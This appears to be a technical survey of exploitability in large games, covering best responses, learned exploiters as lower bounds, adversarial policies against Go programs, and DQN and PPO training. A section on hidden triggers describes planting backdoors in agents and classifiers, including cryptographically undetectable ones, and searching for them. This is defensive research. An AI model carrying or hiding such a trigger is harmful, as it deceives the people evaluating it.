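# Reinforcement-learned best responses as lower bounds on exploitability in large games

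## Frozen agents, best responses and exploitability

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is the amount a worst-case opponent could win from it, beyond what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The idea comes from game theory, and computer poker researchers made it a practical measure of how good a program is. Computers can calculate it exactly in small games, but not in Go or in poker with free choice of bet size. For these larger games, researchers take a finished agent, stop it from learning, and train a second program to beat it. The second program's winnings are evidence of how exploitable the first one is.

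The frozen agent is the agent under test, whose behaviour no longer changes. The exploiter is the program trained, or found by search, to beat it.

### Policies, information states and the value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players' average payoffs u₁ and u₂ satisfy u₁ = −u₂. In Go the payoff is usually 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so an exploiter that wins a fraction w of its games earns an average of 2w − 1 per game. In poker the payoff is the number of chips won or lost.

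A policy, written π, gives a probability to each legal action in every situation where a player may have to act. A poker player cannot see the other player's cards, so many different deals look the same, and the policy must give the same probabilities in all of them. A set of histories that the player cannot tell apart is called an information state (older papers write "information set"). In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so each information state holds a single history. Rock-paper-scissors does have hidden information in this sense, as *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper on a widely used software library for games research, explains. Suppose the first player writes a choice on a slip of paper and lays it face down. The second player then acts without knowing which of three histories has happened.

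Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a game value, the average payoff when both sides play optimally. For player 1 it is

v₁ = max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

By the minimax theorem, player 1's value v₁ in a two-player zero-sum game is the same whether player 1 commits to a policy first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply, or player 2 commits first and player 1 picks the best reply. With perfect play, a player therefore loses nothing by announcing their policy in advance. Player 2's value is v₂ = −v₁. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching alone, and in these games an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least their game value against any opponent.

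Much of this no longer holds in games with more than two players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the traditional definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games, and this is one reason why.

### Exploitability, with an example

A best response to a frozen policy π₁ is any policy for the other seat that wins as much against π₁ as any policy can. Call it b(π₁). The exploitability of π₁ is then

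ε(π₁) = u₂(π₁, b(π₁)) − v₂

The exploitability of π₁ is the best response's expected payoff minus the game's value to the player using that response. Some papers write the same quantity from player 1's side, as v₁ − u₁(π₁, b(π₁)), where v₁ is the game's value to player 1. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π₁ is an equilibrium policy.

Take an agent that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, for a stake of one point. Against it:

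- always rock wins 0.2 of the time and loses 0.3, for an average of −0.1;
- always paper wins 0.5 and loses 0.2, for +0.3;
- always scissors wins 0.3 and loses 0.5, for −0.2.

The best response is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.3 points per game. The game value is 0, so the agent's exploitability is also 0.3 points per game. Mixing in any rock or scissors lowers the profit. For example, an opponent that plays paper four times in five and rock otherwise averages 0.22. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against every opponent, so it can't be exploited but doesn't profit from mistakes either. A best response to one opponent can do badly against others. Always playing paper earns the full 0.3 against this agent but would lose every game to an opponent that always plays scissors.

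Most agents can play from either seat, and the usual summary adds up the two sides. For a pair of policies π = (π₁, π₂),

NashConv(π) = [u₁(b(π₂), π₂) − u₁(π)] + [u₂(π₁, b(π₁)) − u₂(π)]

Each bracket is what one player would gain by switching to a best response. Because u₁(π) and u₂(π) cancel, the sum reduces to the winnings of the two best responses. The game value also drops out, which is convenient because it is unknown in large games. If the example agent plays both seats, its NashConv is 0.6. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which gives 0.3 again. Some papers report the sum and others the average, so reported values for the same agent can differ by a factor of two.

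### Where exact computation stops

Computing an exact best response takes one pass over the game tree. The program starts at the endings, weights the payoff at each by the probability that the frozen agent's actions and chance lead to it, and works backwards. It adds up the values below each point where the frozen agent or chance acts, and chooses the single best action for each of the responder's information states.

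If the agent is a neural network, the program must first run the network in every information state of the game to get its policy. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in games with hidden information, still evaluates its agents this way, on games small enough to allow it. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, is a common test case. It has 936 information states, according to *StratFormer* (2026).

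*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information states in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet. The number of underlying game states is larger still. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) estimates that a plain traversal would take ten years at three billion states a second. The paper's program computed a best response in 76 processor-days, or a little over a day on 72 processors. It walked the much smaller tree of publicly visible events, merged hands that are identical except for swapped suits, and solved thousands of separate parts of the game in parallel.

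No such trick works for the no-limit game. Players may bet any whole number of dollars from the minimum up to their entire stack, which meant up to 20,000 dollars in the version that research programs played in competition from 2010. Johanson counted 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information states in that version, or 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰ after merging equivalent cards. That is roughly 10¹⁴⁷ times as many as in the limit game.

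Go is larger still, with about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on the full 19×19 board. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number in *Combinatorics of Go*. The figure of 10¹⁷² that is also quoted matches a cruder count on MathWorld, which includes illegal positions by letting each of the 361 points be empty, black or white.

### Freezing one player

An exploiter needs to learn good play only in the positions it reaches against one particular opponent, so it does not have to visit every position in the game. Freezing that opponent makes this an ordinary learning problem. Once an agent stops learning, its moves follow fixed probabilities, as card deals and dice rolls do, so the exploiter can treat the agent as part of the environment. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the best policy in this one-player environment is by definition a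 best response. The policy must still be defined on the exploiter's own information states. An exploiter that could see the frozen agent's cards would win more than any legal opponent could, and its winnings could not be used to estimate exploitability.

Reinforcement learning is the standard tool for such problems. A program acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. One of the oldest versions, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from action a in state s, and after each step moves it a little towards what happened:

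Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets the size of the step and γ discounts later rewards. Against the rock-paper-scissors agent above there is no next state, so the formula only averages results. With enough games and small enough steps, the three estimates settle near −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and the program plays paper. It has found the best response without access to the agent's probabilities. In a large game, a neural network replaces the table, and learning is not guaranteed to reach the best response, so the exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

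Most of the strong agents that researchers freeze and attack were trained by self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Both sides keep changing, so each learns against a changing opponent. Certain idealised forms of self-play do converge to a Nash equilibrium. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved this in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* for a method that covers every two-player zero-sum game. But a proof of convergence in the limit doesn't guarantee that a network is close to equilibrium when its training is stopped. The network has also seen only the kind of play that self-play produces, and an opponent may use legal moves to lead it into unfamiliar situations.

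Strong agents also use tree search, looking ahead through possible continuations before they move. The usual method in Go is Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation walks down from the current position, favouring moves that the network gives high probability or that have scored well in earlier simulations, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network estimates who is winning there, and the program passes the estimate back up the path. After many simulations, the program generally plays the move it has explored most. The number of visits measures the amount of search per move. An agent with 4,096 visits and the same network with none are different policies, each with its own exploitability, so a result about a frozen agent should state the amount of search.

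### Why winning matches is not enough

The more familiar way to judge an agent is by its results against other agents. Exact calculation of exploitability in limit hold'em made it possible to compare the two methods for poker programs. Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or mbb/h. A strong professional hopes to win about 50 mbb/h, and an agent that folds every hand loses 750. Four of the entrants lost no more than 9 mbb/h to the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, so judged by match results, the five were nearly equal. But their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h, and Rockhopper's was 300, more than twice that of the least exploitable program.

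Rating systems inherit the problem. The Elo system, which chess and Go use, gives each player one number r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A single rating per player can describe skill only if it is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, which predicts an even match between any two of them although the winner is certain. Such cycles also occur among Go programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one between two variants of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen. The first variant beat the second in 70 percent of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60 percent. Elo ratings fitted to a wider pool of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three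 pairings. Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents, and an agent can raise its rating by playing many copies of an opponent it beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a fix called Nash averaging, which rates agents by their results against an equilibrium mixture of all the agents entered, so that adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings. It handles cycles among the agents in the table but can't account for opponents that nobody entered, and the worst-case opponent is nearly always one of those.

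Researchers disagree about how common such cycles are among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each beating the next and the last beating the first. In their construction, players use early moves as a code to identify themselves, then win or lose by arrangement. Nobody trying to win would play like that, and Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that cycles are plentiful at middling skill and become rarer among the strongest players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in records of human games from two online chess servers.

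*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) poses a difficulty for this hypothesis. The exploiters trained for the paper beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo beats human professionals, yet ordinary amateurs beat the exploiters. In the idealised model of Czarnecki and colleagues, strategies fall into layers and each layer beats all those below it, so a cycle has to fit inside one layer. KataGo and ordinary amateurs would then share a layer, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow peak at the top. Games among skilled humans may well be as transitive as the hypothesis holds, since the exploiters are not drawn from that population.

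Exploitability measures how badly an agent does in the worst case, but not how hard that case is for an opponent to find. When only wins and losses count, a superb chess program with one losing line that an opponent can force is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues give this example and suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts winning. Davis (2015) similarly objects that, in poker, exploitability does not account for how likely the worst case is and can correlate poorly with results against actual opponents. Someone choosing a program for a tournament might reasonably prefer match results. Exploitability matters more when an opponent can study the agent first and play it as often as it likes.

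### One object, several names

Three lines of research arrived at this measurement and still use different terms. Poker researchers were trying to approximate equilibrium policies, so they naturally measured distance from equilibrium, and they speak of best responses and exploitability. Researchers who evaluate game-playing AI in general wanted a measure that did not depend on poker knowledge. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al., 2022, conference version) calls its learned opponent an approximate best response and the NashConv computed with it "approximate NashConv". The third line grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. Its researchers call the exploiter an adversary or adversarial policy and the frozen agent the victim, and their main result tends to be a win rate. Wang and colleagues, who belong to this third group,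 make the connection explicit by describing adversarial policies as giving a lower bound on exploitability.

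## Why an exploiter's winnings give only a lower bound

Exploitability depends on the most that any opponent can win from the frozen agent, and no single opponent can win more than that maximum. For an exploiter e in player 2's seat,

u₂(π₁, e) ≤ max over π₂ of u₂(π₁, π₂) = u₂(π₁, b(π₁))

Subtracting the game value v₂ from both ends gives

u₂(π₁, e) − v₂ ≤ ε(π₁)

Any exploiter gives a valid lower bound, whether it is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a human player. The highest bound is the most informative.

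The rock-paper-scissors agent from the last section plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. If training stops early, the exploiter might play paper and rock equally often. Paper earns an average of 0.3 per game and rock loses 0.1, so the exploiter averages 0.1. We can conclude from this result that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.1, but not that an exploiter could have earned 0.3. An exploiter that always played rock would give a bound of −0.1, which is useless because exploitability is never negative.

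Approximate NashConv applies the same reasoning to both seats. With learned exploiters e₁ and e₂ in place of the best responses,

approximate NashConv(π) = u₁(e₁, π₂) + u₂(π₁, e₂) ≤ NashConv(π)

If the half-trained exploiter plays both seats, the approximate value is 0.2 and the true value is 0.6. *Approximate Exploitability* points out that the two values are equal only when the exploiters win as much as exact best responses would.

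The gap between an exploiter's winnings and the true exploitability can be large. The same paper compares results against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, for versions of local best response. This poker-specific method looks one action ahead and estimates the rest with a hand-made formula. With a menu of 56 bet sizes, it won 763 mbb/h. When researchers made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763 mbb/h. A true best response can't gain from having fewer options, so the unrestricted version fell at least 3,000 mbb/h short of one. Both numbers are valid lower bounds, but someone with only the smaller one couldn't have known how far it was below the true exploitability.

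### When the bound holds

The agent's policy has to stay fixed during the test games. If the agent keeps learning, or adjusts based on earlier games, the exploiter plays against a series of different policies, and its average winnings give a lower bound only on their average exploitability. The exploiter, however, can train against weaker versions of the agent or an imitation of it, and can keep learning during the test, because its expected winnings in any one game still can't exceed the best response's.

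The exploiter must also play legally and use only its own information. It may know the agent's policy, since a best response is defined as the best reply to a known policy. Wang and colleagues let their exploiters query KataGo's network on any position, but during the game the exploiters could only place stones or pass. The exploiter may not know the agent's hidden cards or random draws. In rock-paper-scissors, an exploiter that could predict those draws would win a full point every game, even against the equilibrium policy, whose exploitability is zero. If such information leaks, for instance through a shared random number generator, the exploiter's winnings may exceed the true exploitability, so they are not a valid lower bound.

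An exploiter's winnings give a lower bound only for the agent it played, which is easy to forget once that agent has been patched. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. They then gave KataGo a rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a new exploiter against the patched program. Its wins bound the exploitability of the patched program only. To learn about the original, they had to play the new exploiter against it in separate games, and the exploiter won most of those too.

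The bound also depends on the rules, because they determine the payoffs. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* describes a Go exploiter that won through the way computers score a finished game. Human players remove stones that are certain to be captured before counting, but most computer Go environments leave them on the board. The exploited agent lost positions that human players would have scored as wins for it. The result is a valid lower bound for Go under computer rules, but it is little evidence of how exploitable the agent is in the game people play.

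### The 50 percent threshold

Researchers usually report Go and chess results as win rates. With the last section's payoffs and draws counted as half a win, a win rate of p means average winnings of 2p − 1 per game. If the exploiter plays half its games from each seat, these average winnings are half the approximate NashConv, so the agent's exploitability, averaged over the seats, is at least 2p − 1. A win rate of 97 percent gives a bound of 0.94, and 60 percent gives 0.2. The formula gives −0.06 at 47 percent and −0.6 at 20 percent, but neither value proves that the agent is exploitable, since even a copy of the agent would score 50 percent against it without having found any weakness.

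Even a perfect Go agent could lose close to half its games. White normally gets extra points, including a half point, for moving second. The half point rules out draws, so one colour must win under perfect play, though nobody knows which one on the full board. A perfect agent would always win with that colour but might lose every game with the other, and an exploiter's 47 percent win rate could come entirely from those losses.

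Separate win rates for each colour are more informative than the average. A perfect agent never loses with the colour that wins under perfect play, so an agent's exploitability is at least the smaller of an exploiter's win rates as Black and as White. But a lower bound above zero is easy to obtain. An agent's games against itself provide one as soon as each colour has won a few, and nobody thought Go programs were perfect. Wang and colleagues assume that KataGo has weak spots, since optimal play in a game as complex as Go is out of reach.

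The aim was to find out whether a much weaker player could exploit one of the agent's weak spots. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below the agent should win about 0.3 percent of their games. If a player who earned that rating against other opponents wins 20 percent, the agent is making mistakes against this player that it doesn't make against others. At p = 0.2 the lower bound 2p − 1 is negative, so it gives no information about exploitability, but the result is still good evidence of a specific flaw.

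A stronger Go program that beats the agent in 60 percent of games gives a valid positive lower bound, but shows only that the agent could play better Go. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call such a program an attack, even if it took far less computation to train than KataGo. They look for a cycle like the one in which their exploiters beat KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and those amateurs beat the exploiters. They also report how much computation the exploiter used, to rule out that it won just by training longer or searching deeper.

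### Why lower bounds do not rank agents

A deterministic agent always makes the same move in the same position, so anyone who beats it once can replay the same moves and beat it every time. In Go, the exploitability of such an agent, averaged over the seats, is 1 if some line of play beats it when it has the winning colour, because the best response plays that line in every game, and 0 otherwise. In chess, draws add one value in between. This explains the last section's example of the superb chess program with one losing line. Many real programs play with some randomness, which allows other values, but with no perfect Go or chess program in sight, the true figure for most of them is probably close to the maximum. The preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* calls exact exploitability in these games neither feasible nor useful.

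If most agents are near the maximum, differences between measured bounds mainly reflect how well each exploiter did. In the conference version of *Approximate Exploitability*, the same kind of exploiter won roughly 20 percent of games against one variant of a Go agent and 40 percent against another. The paper concluded that the first variant was less exploitable, but both rates are below 50 percent, so neither gives a positive bound. Win rates later rose well above half with a curriculum, which starts the exploiter on easier versions of the agent. Even two positive bounds would not show which agent is less exploitable. An agent with a lower bound of 0.2 may have a true exploitability of 0.9, while another with a lower bound of 0.4 may have exactly 0.4. To show that one agent is less exploitable than another, we need an upper bound on its exploitability that is below the other's lower bound.

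Training an exploiter for the same amount of time against two agents can show only that one is harder to exploit with that method and amount of training. In Leduc hold'em, the paper compares a policy that always folds with one from CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, stopped after seven rounds. Their exact exploitabilities are nearly the same, 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy.

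### An agent with a hidden trigger

A lower bound can fall far short of an agent's true exploitability. For example, a hypothetical agent could play Go perfectly but resign whenever the opponent's first k moves match a secret sequence. Its exploitability is 1, because a best response plays the sequence and wins every game from either seat. An opponent that never plays the sequence faces a perfect player and wins at most half its games, so it gives a bound of at most zero.

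Suppose there are 250 legal moves per turn and k = 4. There are then 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, possible sequences. The probability that a million games with random opening moves include the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/250⁴)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00026

or about 0.03 percent. An even chance would take 2.7 billion games. With k = 10 the number of sequences is around 10²⁴, and random play is hopeless.

Reinforcement learning does no better here. An exploiter that gets three of the four moves right earns the same as one that gets none right, so it has nothing to learn from until it finds all four. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version of this problem, the "combination lock", to show why exploration matters. At each step one action leads further along a chain and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. The number of episodes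 needed to reach it by choosing at random grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A learner that can see how far along it is can do much better by returning to the furthest point reached and trying something new, but the hidden-trigger agent gives no such sign of progress.

No learning method can be reliably fast if it gets essentially no feedback along the way. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved this for problems with K actions per step and H steps. For any algorithm, there is such a problem on which it must play on the order of K^H episodes, or it will fail to find a nearly optimal policy at least a third of the time. With K = 250 and H = 4, K^H is about 3.9 billion.

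Knowing the rules isn't enough either. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) constructed problems in which the learner knows exactly where each action leads and has features from which a linear rule could pick every best action. The learner can still need exponentially many episodes because it doesn't know where the reward is. These are worst-case theorems, and an ordinary agent's flaws may be much easier to find. But as Wang and colleagues note, self-play training tends to find and remove any exploit that is easy to discover, so those that survive in a finished agent are likely to be harder to find.

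People can also plant triggers on purpose. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built agents for simulated two-player contests such as sumo wrestling. The agents play normally until the opponent shows the trigger behaviour, which in these experiments was standing still, and then start to lose. They trained a network for each agent to imitate a mixture of two policies, one that tries to win and one that fails as quickly as possible.

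Researchers have since tried to find planted triggers by search. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, ran three methods against the same frozen agents, with up to 1,000 episodes per attempt. The figures are the share of attempts that found a working trigger:

| Method | Humanoid racing game | Wireless network simulator, least responsive triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 3% | 1.5% |
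| Learned probing policy | 61% | 12% |
| Tree search | 99.7% | 73.5% |

The wireless simulator is not a zero-sum game, but the same lesson applies to games that are. An evaluator who had tried only random actions would nearly always have reported that both kinds of agent were clean. Tree search did so well because it concentrates on action sequences that have already made the agent perform worse. This works only if the agent's performance drops visibly along the way, and the invented Go agent's does not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers.

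Cryptography gives a stronger reason for doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use a digital signature scheme to hide a trigger in any classifier. The altered classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which is easy to check but, under standard assumptions, infeasible to forge without the secret key. Someone without the key who can query both the clean and the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. For some simple kinds of network, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read all the weights. The paper covers only classifiers, but a game-playing program could in principle run the same signature check on its opponent's moves. No efficient exploiter without the key could then be expected to find the trigger.

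This does not apply to every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who work only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the network to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training to learn what the trigger is. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The argument does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers used for training. The defender must also already have examples of the trigger, whereas an exploiter has to find the first one.

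### What an upper bound would take

An upper bound has to cover every possible opponent. The direct way to get one is the full traversal described in the last section. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) comes with a library that does this for five benchmark games, using memory and time proportional to the number of information states. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit of its exact evaluation at about 10⁵ information states, and describes the bounds available for larger games as "heuristic rather than certified". That description slightly understates the value of learned exploiters, whose expected winnings are a sound lower bound, but larger games do lack a matching upper bound.

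An upper bound on exploitability can sometimes be computed without visiting the whole game tree. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) defines a certificate as a pair of policies together with an explored part of the game. It also includes the lowest and highest payoffs that could follow from each point where exploration stopped. To check one player's policy, a program computes the opponent's best response within the explored part, assuming that every unexplored branch pays the opponent the most it could. The real best response cannot earn more than this, so the result is an upper bound. The check takes time proportional to the size of the certificate.

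After a million failed attacks on the hidden-trigger agent, the method still gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. The upper bound stays at 1 because billions of opening sequences remain unexplored, and any of them might let the opponent win 1. It falls only when exploration has covered the agent's replies to every sequence.

In a game like Go or chess, a certificate for a perfect player needs to include only one move at each of that player's turns, but every legal move at each of the opponent's. Zhang and Sandholm show that such a certificate has roughly the square root of the number of nodes in the full game tree. Even with this huge saving, the certificate is far too large to build in practice. A game of 200 moves with 250 choices at each has about 10⁴⁸⁰ possible sequences of moves, so the certificate would need about 10²⁴⁰ nodes.

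Hidden information can remove even this saving. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of a repeated guessing game in which only one player learns the other's past choices, where any good certificate must contain nearly the whole tree. They also prove that finding the smallest certificate is computationally hard, even approximately. In experiments, however, they found an exact certificate with about 337,000 nodes for a version of Leduc hold'em whose tree is infinite because the number of raises is not capped. That is 9.4 percent of the 3.6 million nodes the game has if it allows at most 12 raises in a row, and they could trim it to 3 percent. But the largest finite game they report has 8.5 million nodes, a tiny fraction of the number in no-limit poker.

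A later paper, Zhang and Sandholm's *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), needs less access to the game. Its algorithm only plays the game from start to finish, as a reinforcement learner does, and produces bounds that hold with high probability. The guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to √(log t / t) after t games, and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. However, the constant factor depends on the game and grows with its size.

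Both papers build their own policies alongside the certificates. Certifying an agent that someone else trained is harder. Zhang and Sandholm's basic construction includes every position that a player could reach against the other's policy. A typical neural network gives every legal move a nonzero probability, so for such an agent the construction includes the entire game. The first paper leaves open how to find the smallest sufficient part of the tree for a given pair of policies.

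## Training an exploiter with model-free reinforcement learning

For most trained agents in large games, nobody can compute a useful upper bound on exploitability. Researchers therefore try to raise the lower bound, usually by training an exploiter with reinforcement learning. The simplest methods are model-free, meaning the exploiter learns only from the games it plays and never uses the rules to look ahead. These methods only require the frozen agent to return a move when given a position, whether the move comes from a neural network, a search or a table.

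### The training loop

The first step is to hold constant everything that affects the target agent's moves: the network's weights, the amount of search and any setting that controls how randomly it plays. Some agents also make random choices that last for a whole game. *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) describes a poker agent that saves a network at every training iteration, picks one of the saved networks at random before each hand, and uses it for the whole hand. Picking a new network before every move would test a different policy.

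The researcher then writes a wrapper, code that turns the two-player game into a one-player environment. When the exploiter chooses an action, the wrapper carries it out, deals any cards that are due, and runs the frozen agent until the exploiter has to act again or the game ends. It then passes the exploiter an observation and a reward.

The observation should contain everything the exploiter may legally know and nothing else. In poker this means its own cards, the public cards and all the betting so far, which carries information about the agent's hidden cards. In *OpenHoldem*, a benchmark for no-limit hold'em, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that their own poker agent's Elo rating fell from 1597 to 896 without the betting history.

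The reward is normally the game's payoff, such as the chips won in poker, and is zero until the game ends. Researchers can add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, but the final test uses only the game's payoff. Training must cover both seats because NashConv sums the gains from a best response in each. Researchers can train one exploiter per seat or a single exploiter that receives its seat as an input.

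Training alternates between playing games and updating the exploiter's network. The exploiter must sometimes try actions that look bad, since it can't otherwise find out whether they work. A common method is to play a random action with a probability that shrinks over time. Steinberger and colleagues lowered this probability from 30 percent to 2 percent.

When training ends, the researcher freezes the exploiter too, switches off its random actions, plays new games against the agent and reports the average payoff. Results from the training games would usually understate this payoff, because they include random moves and the exploiter's early, weaker play. If the researcher saves several versions of the exploiter and picks the one with the best results, some of its success is probably luck, and the researcher can only measure how much by playing further games with it.

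### Double DQN

A deep Q-network, or DQN, extends Q-learning to games that are too large for a table. A neural network with weights θ takes the exploiter's information state s and outputs an estimate Q(s, a; θ) for every legal action a. The program stores each step in a replay buffer, recording the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in which the exploiter makes a decision. It then trains the network on random samples from the buffer, so it can learn from the same game many times.

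Plain DQN moves its estimate towards r plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates introduces an upward bias. If two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, at least one estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 0.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced in 2015, reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to value it. The second network is an older copy of the first, with weights θ⁻ that the program refreshes at intervals. The update is

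a* = the action a′ with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻)

θ ← θ + α [y − Q(s, a; θ)] · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

Here ∇Q is the direction of weight change that raises the estimate fastest, and α and γ are the step size and discount, as before. If the game is over, y is r. In the example, a second network with independent errors would give the chosen action an estimated value of 0 on average. The errors of an older copy are not fully independent, so some bias remains.

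This bias can slow the exploiter's learning but can't invalidate the lower bound, as long as the researcher reports actual winnings. The network's own estimates don't provide a valid lower bound because they may well exceed what any opponent could win.

After training, the exploiter always plays the action with the highest estimated value. Playing deterministically doesn't limit how much it can win against a frozen agent, because a fixed policy always has a deterministic best response. A deterministic policy would be a poor way to play poker against an opponent who can adapt.

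### Proximal policy optimization

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a table of action values. Many of them are actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the expected payoff V(s) from each state. If an action leads to a higher payoff than the critic's estimate, its advantage A is positive, and training makes the action more probable.

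Large updates can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, limits them by comparing the new probability of an action with the probability it had when the exploiter played it:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The actor's weights then change so as to increase the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and c is typically 0.2. Suppose that the exploiter bluffed with probability 0.20 and the bluff worked. The formula rewards raising that probability to 0.24 but gives nothing for going further. If the bluff failed, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.16. The program then collects new games and repeats the process. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimates and the actual returns.

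Li and colleagues found plain PPO hard to train in no-limit poker. PPO's objective does not limit the penalty on an action that has a negative advantage and has become much more probable, and the large swings in winnings also produced large errors in the critic. They capped the penalty and kept the critic's targets within the number of chips each side had put in. With the same amount of training data, their agent reached an Elo rating of 1597, compared with 1257 for ordinary PPO. Their agent trained through self-play, but an exploiter for the same game would have to learn from equally noisy results.

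The choice of method depends partly on the frozen agent and the game. Double DQN can reuse data from old games, which helps when the agent is slow and new games take a long time to play. But its network has to output a value for every action, which is infeasible when a game has billions of actions.

### Early exploiters in robotics and poker

In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained exploiters with PPO in simulated contests between robots. Their opponents were frozen agents that an earlier project had trained by self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The exploiter playing the blocker never learned to block. It collapsed on the ground in odd positions, and the runner often fell over by itself. The exploiters needed less than 3 percent as much training experience as the agents they beat.

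The researchers then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the exploiter almost every time, although it did worse than before against ordinary blockers. This showed that the exploiter had won by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

Steinberger and colleagues used a learned exploiter to track how close their poker agent was to equilibrium. They tested it in Flop Hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the first three public cards and the second round of betting. Their double-DQN exploiter trained for 50,000 iterations of 512 steps, or 25.6 million steps, with a replay buffer of 400,000 information states. Each evaluation, including a final test of a million hands, took 12 hours on six processors.

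Several exploiters trained separately against the same agent reached similar winnings, so the measurement is repeatable. It still may not be close to the true exploitability, because exploiters trained in the same way may all miss the same weakness. Steinberger and colleagues also concluded that DREAM reached a far lower exploitability than an older method, neural fictitious self-play, but their measurements show only that this kind of exploiter won less from DREAM.

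Li and colleagues included a learned best response among OpenHoldem's standard tests and suggested training it with DQN or PPO. For their own reinforcement-learned agent, however, they reported a test with local best response, which lost to the agent by more than 335 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. They took this as a sign of low exploitability, but it is weak evidence because local best response fell far short of a true best response against Slumbot.

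### Diplomacy and the imitation problem

Some frozen agents are too slow to train against. Researchers ran into this problem with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they may not talk to each other. A player wins outright by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. In a draw, each player's score is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The seven scores always add to 100 percent, so equally good players average 14.3 percent each.

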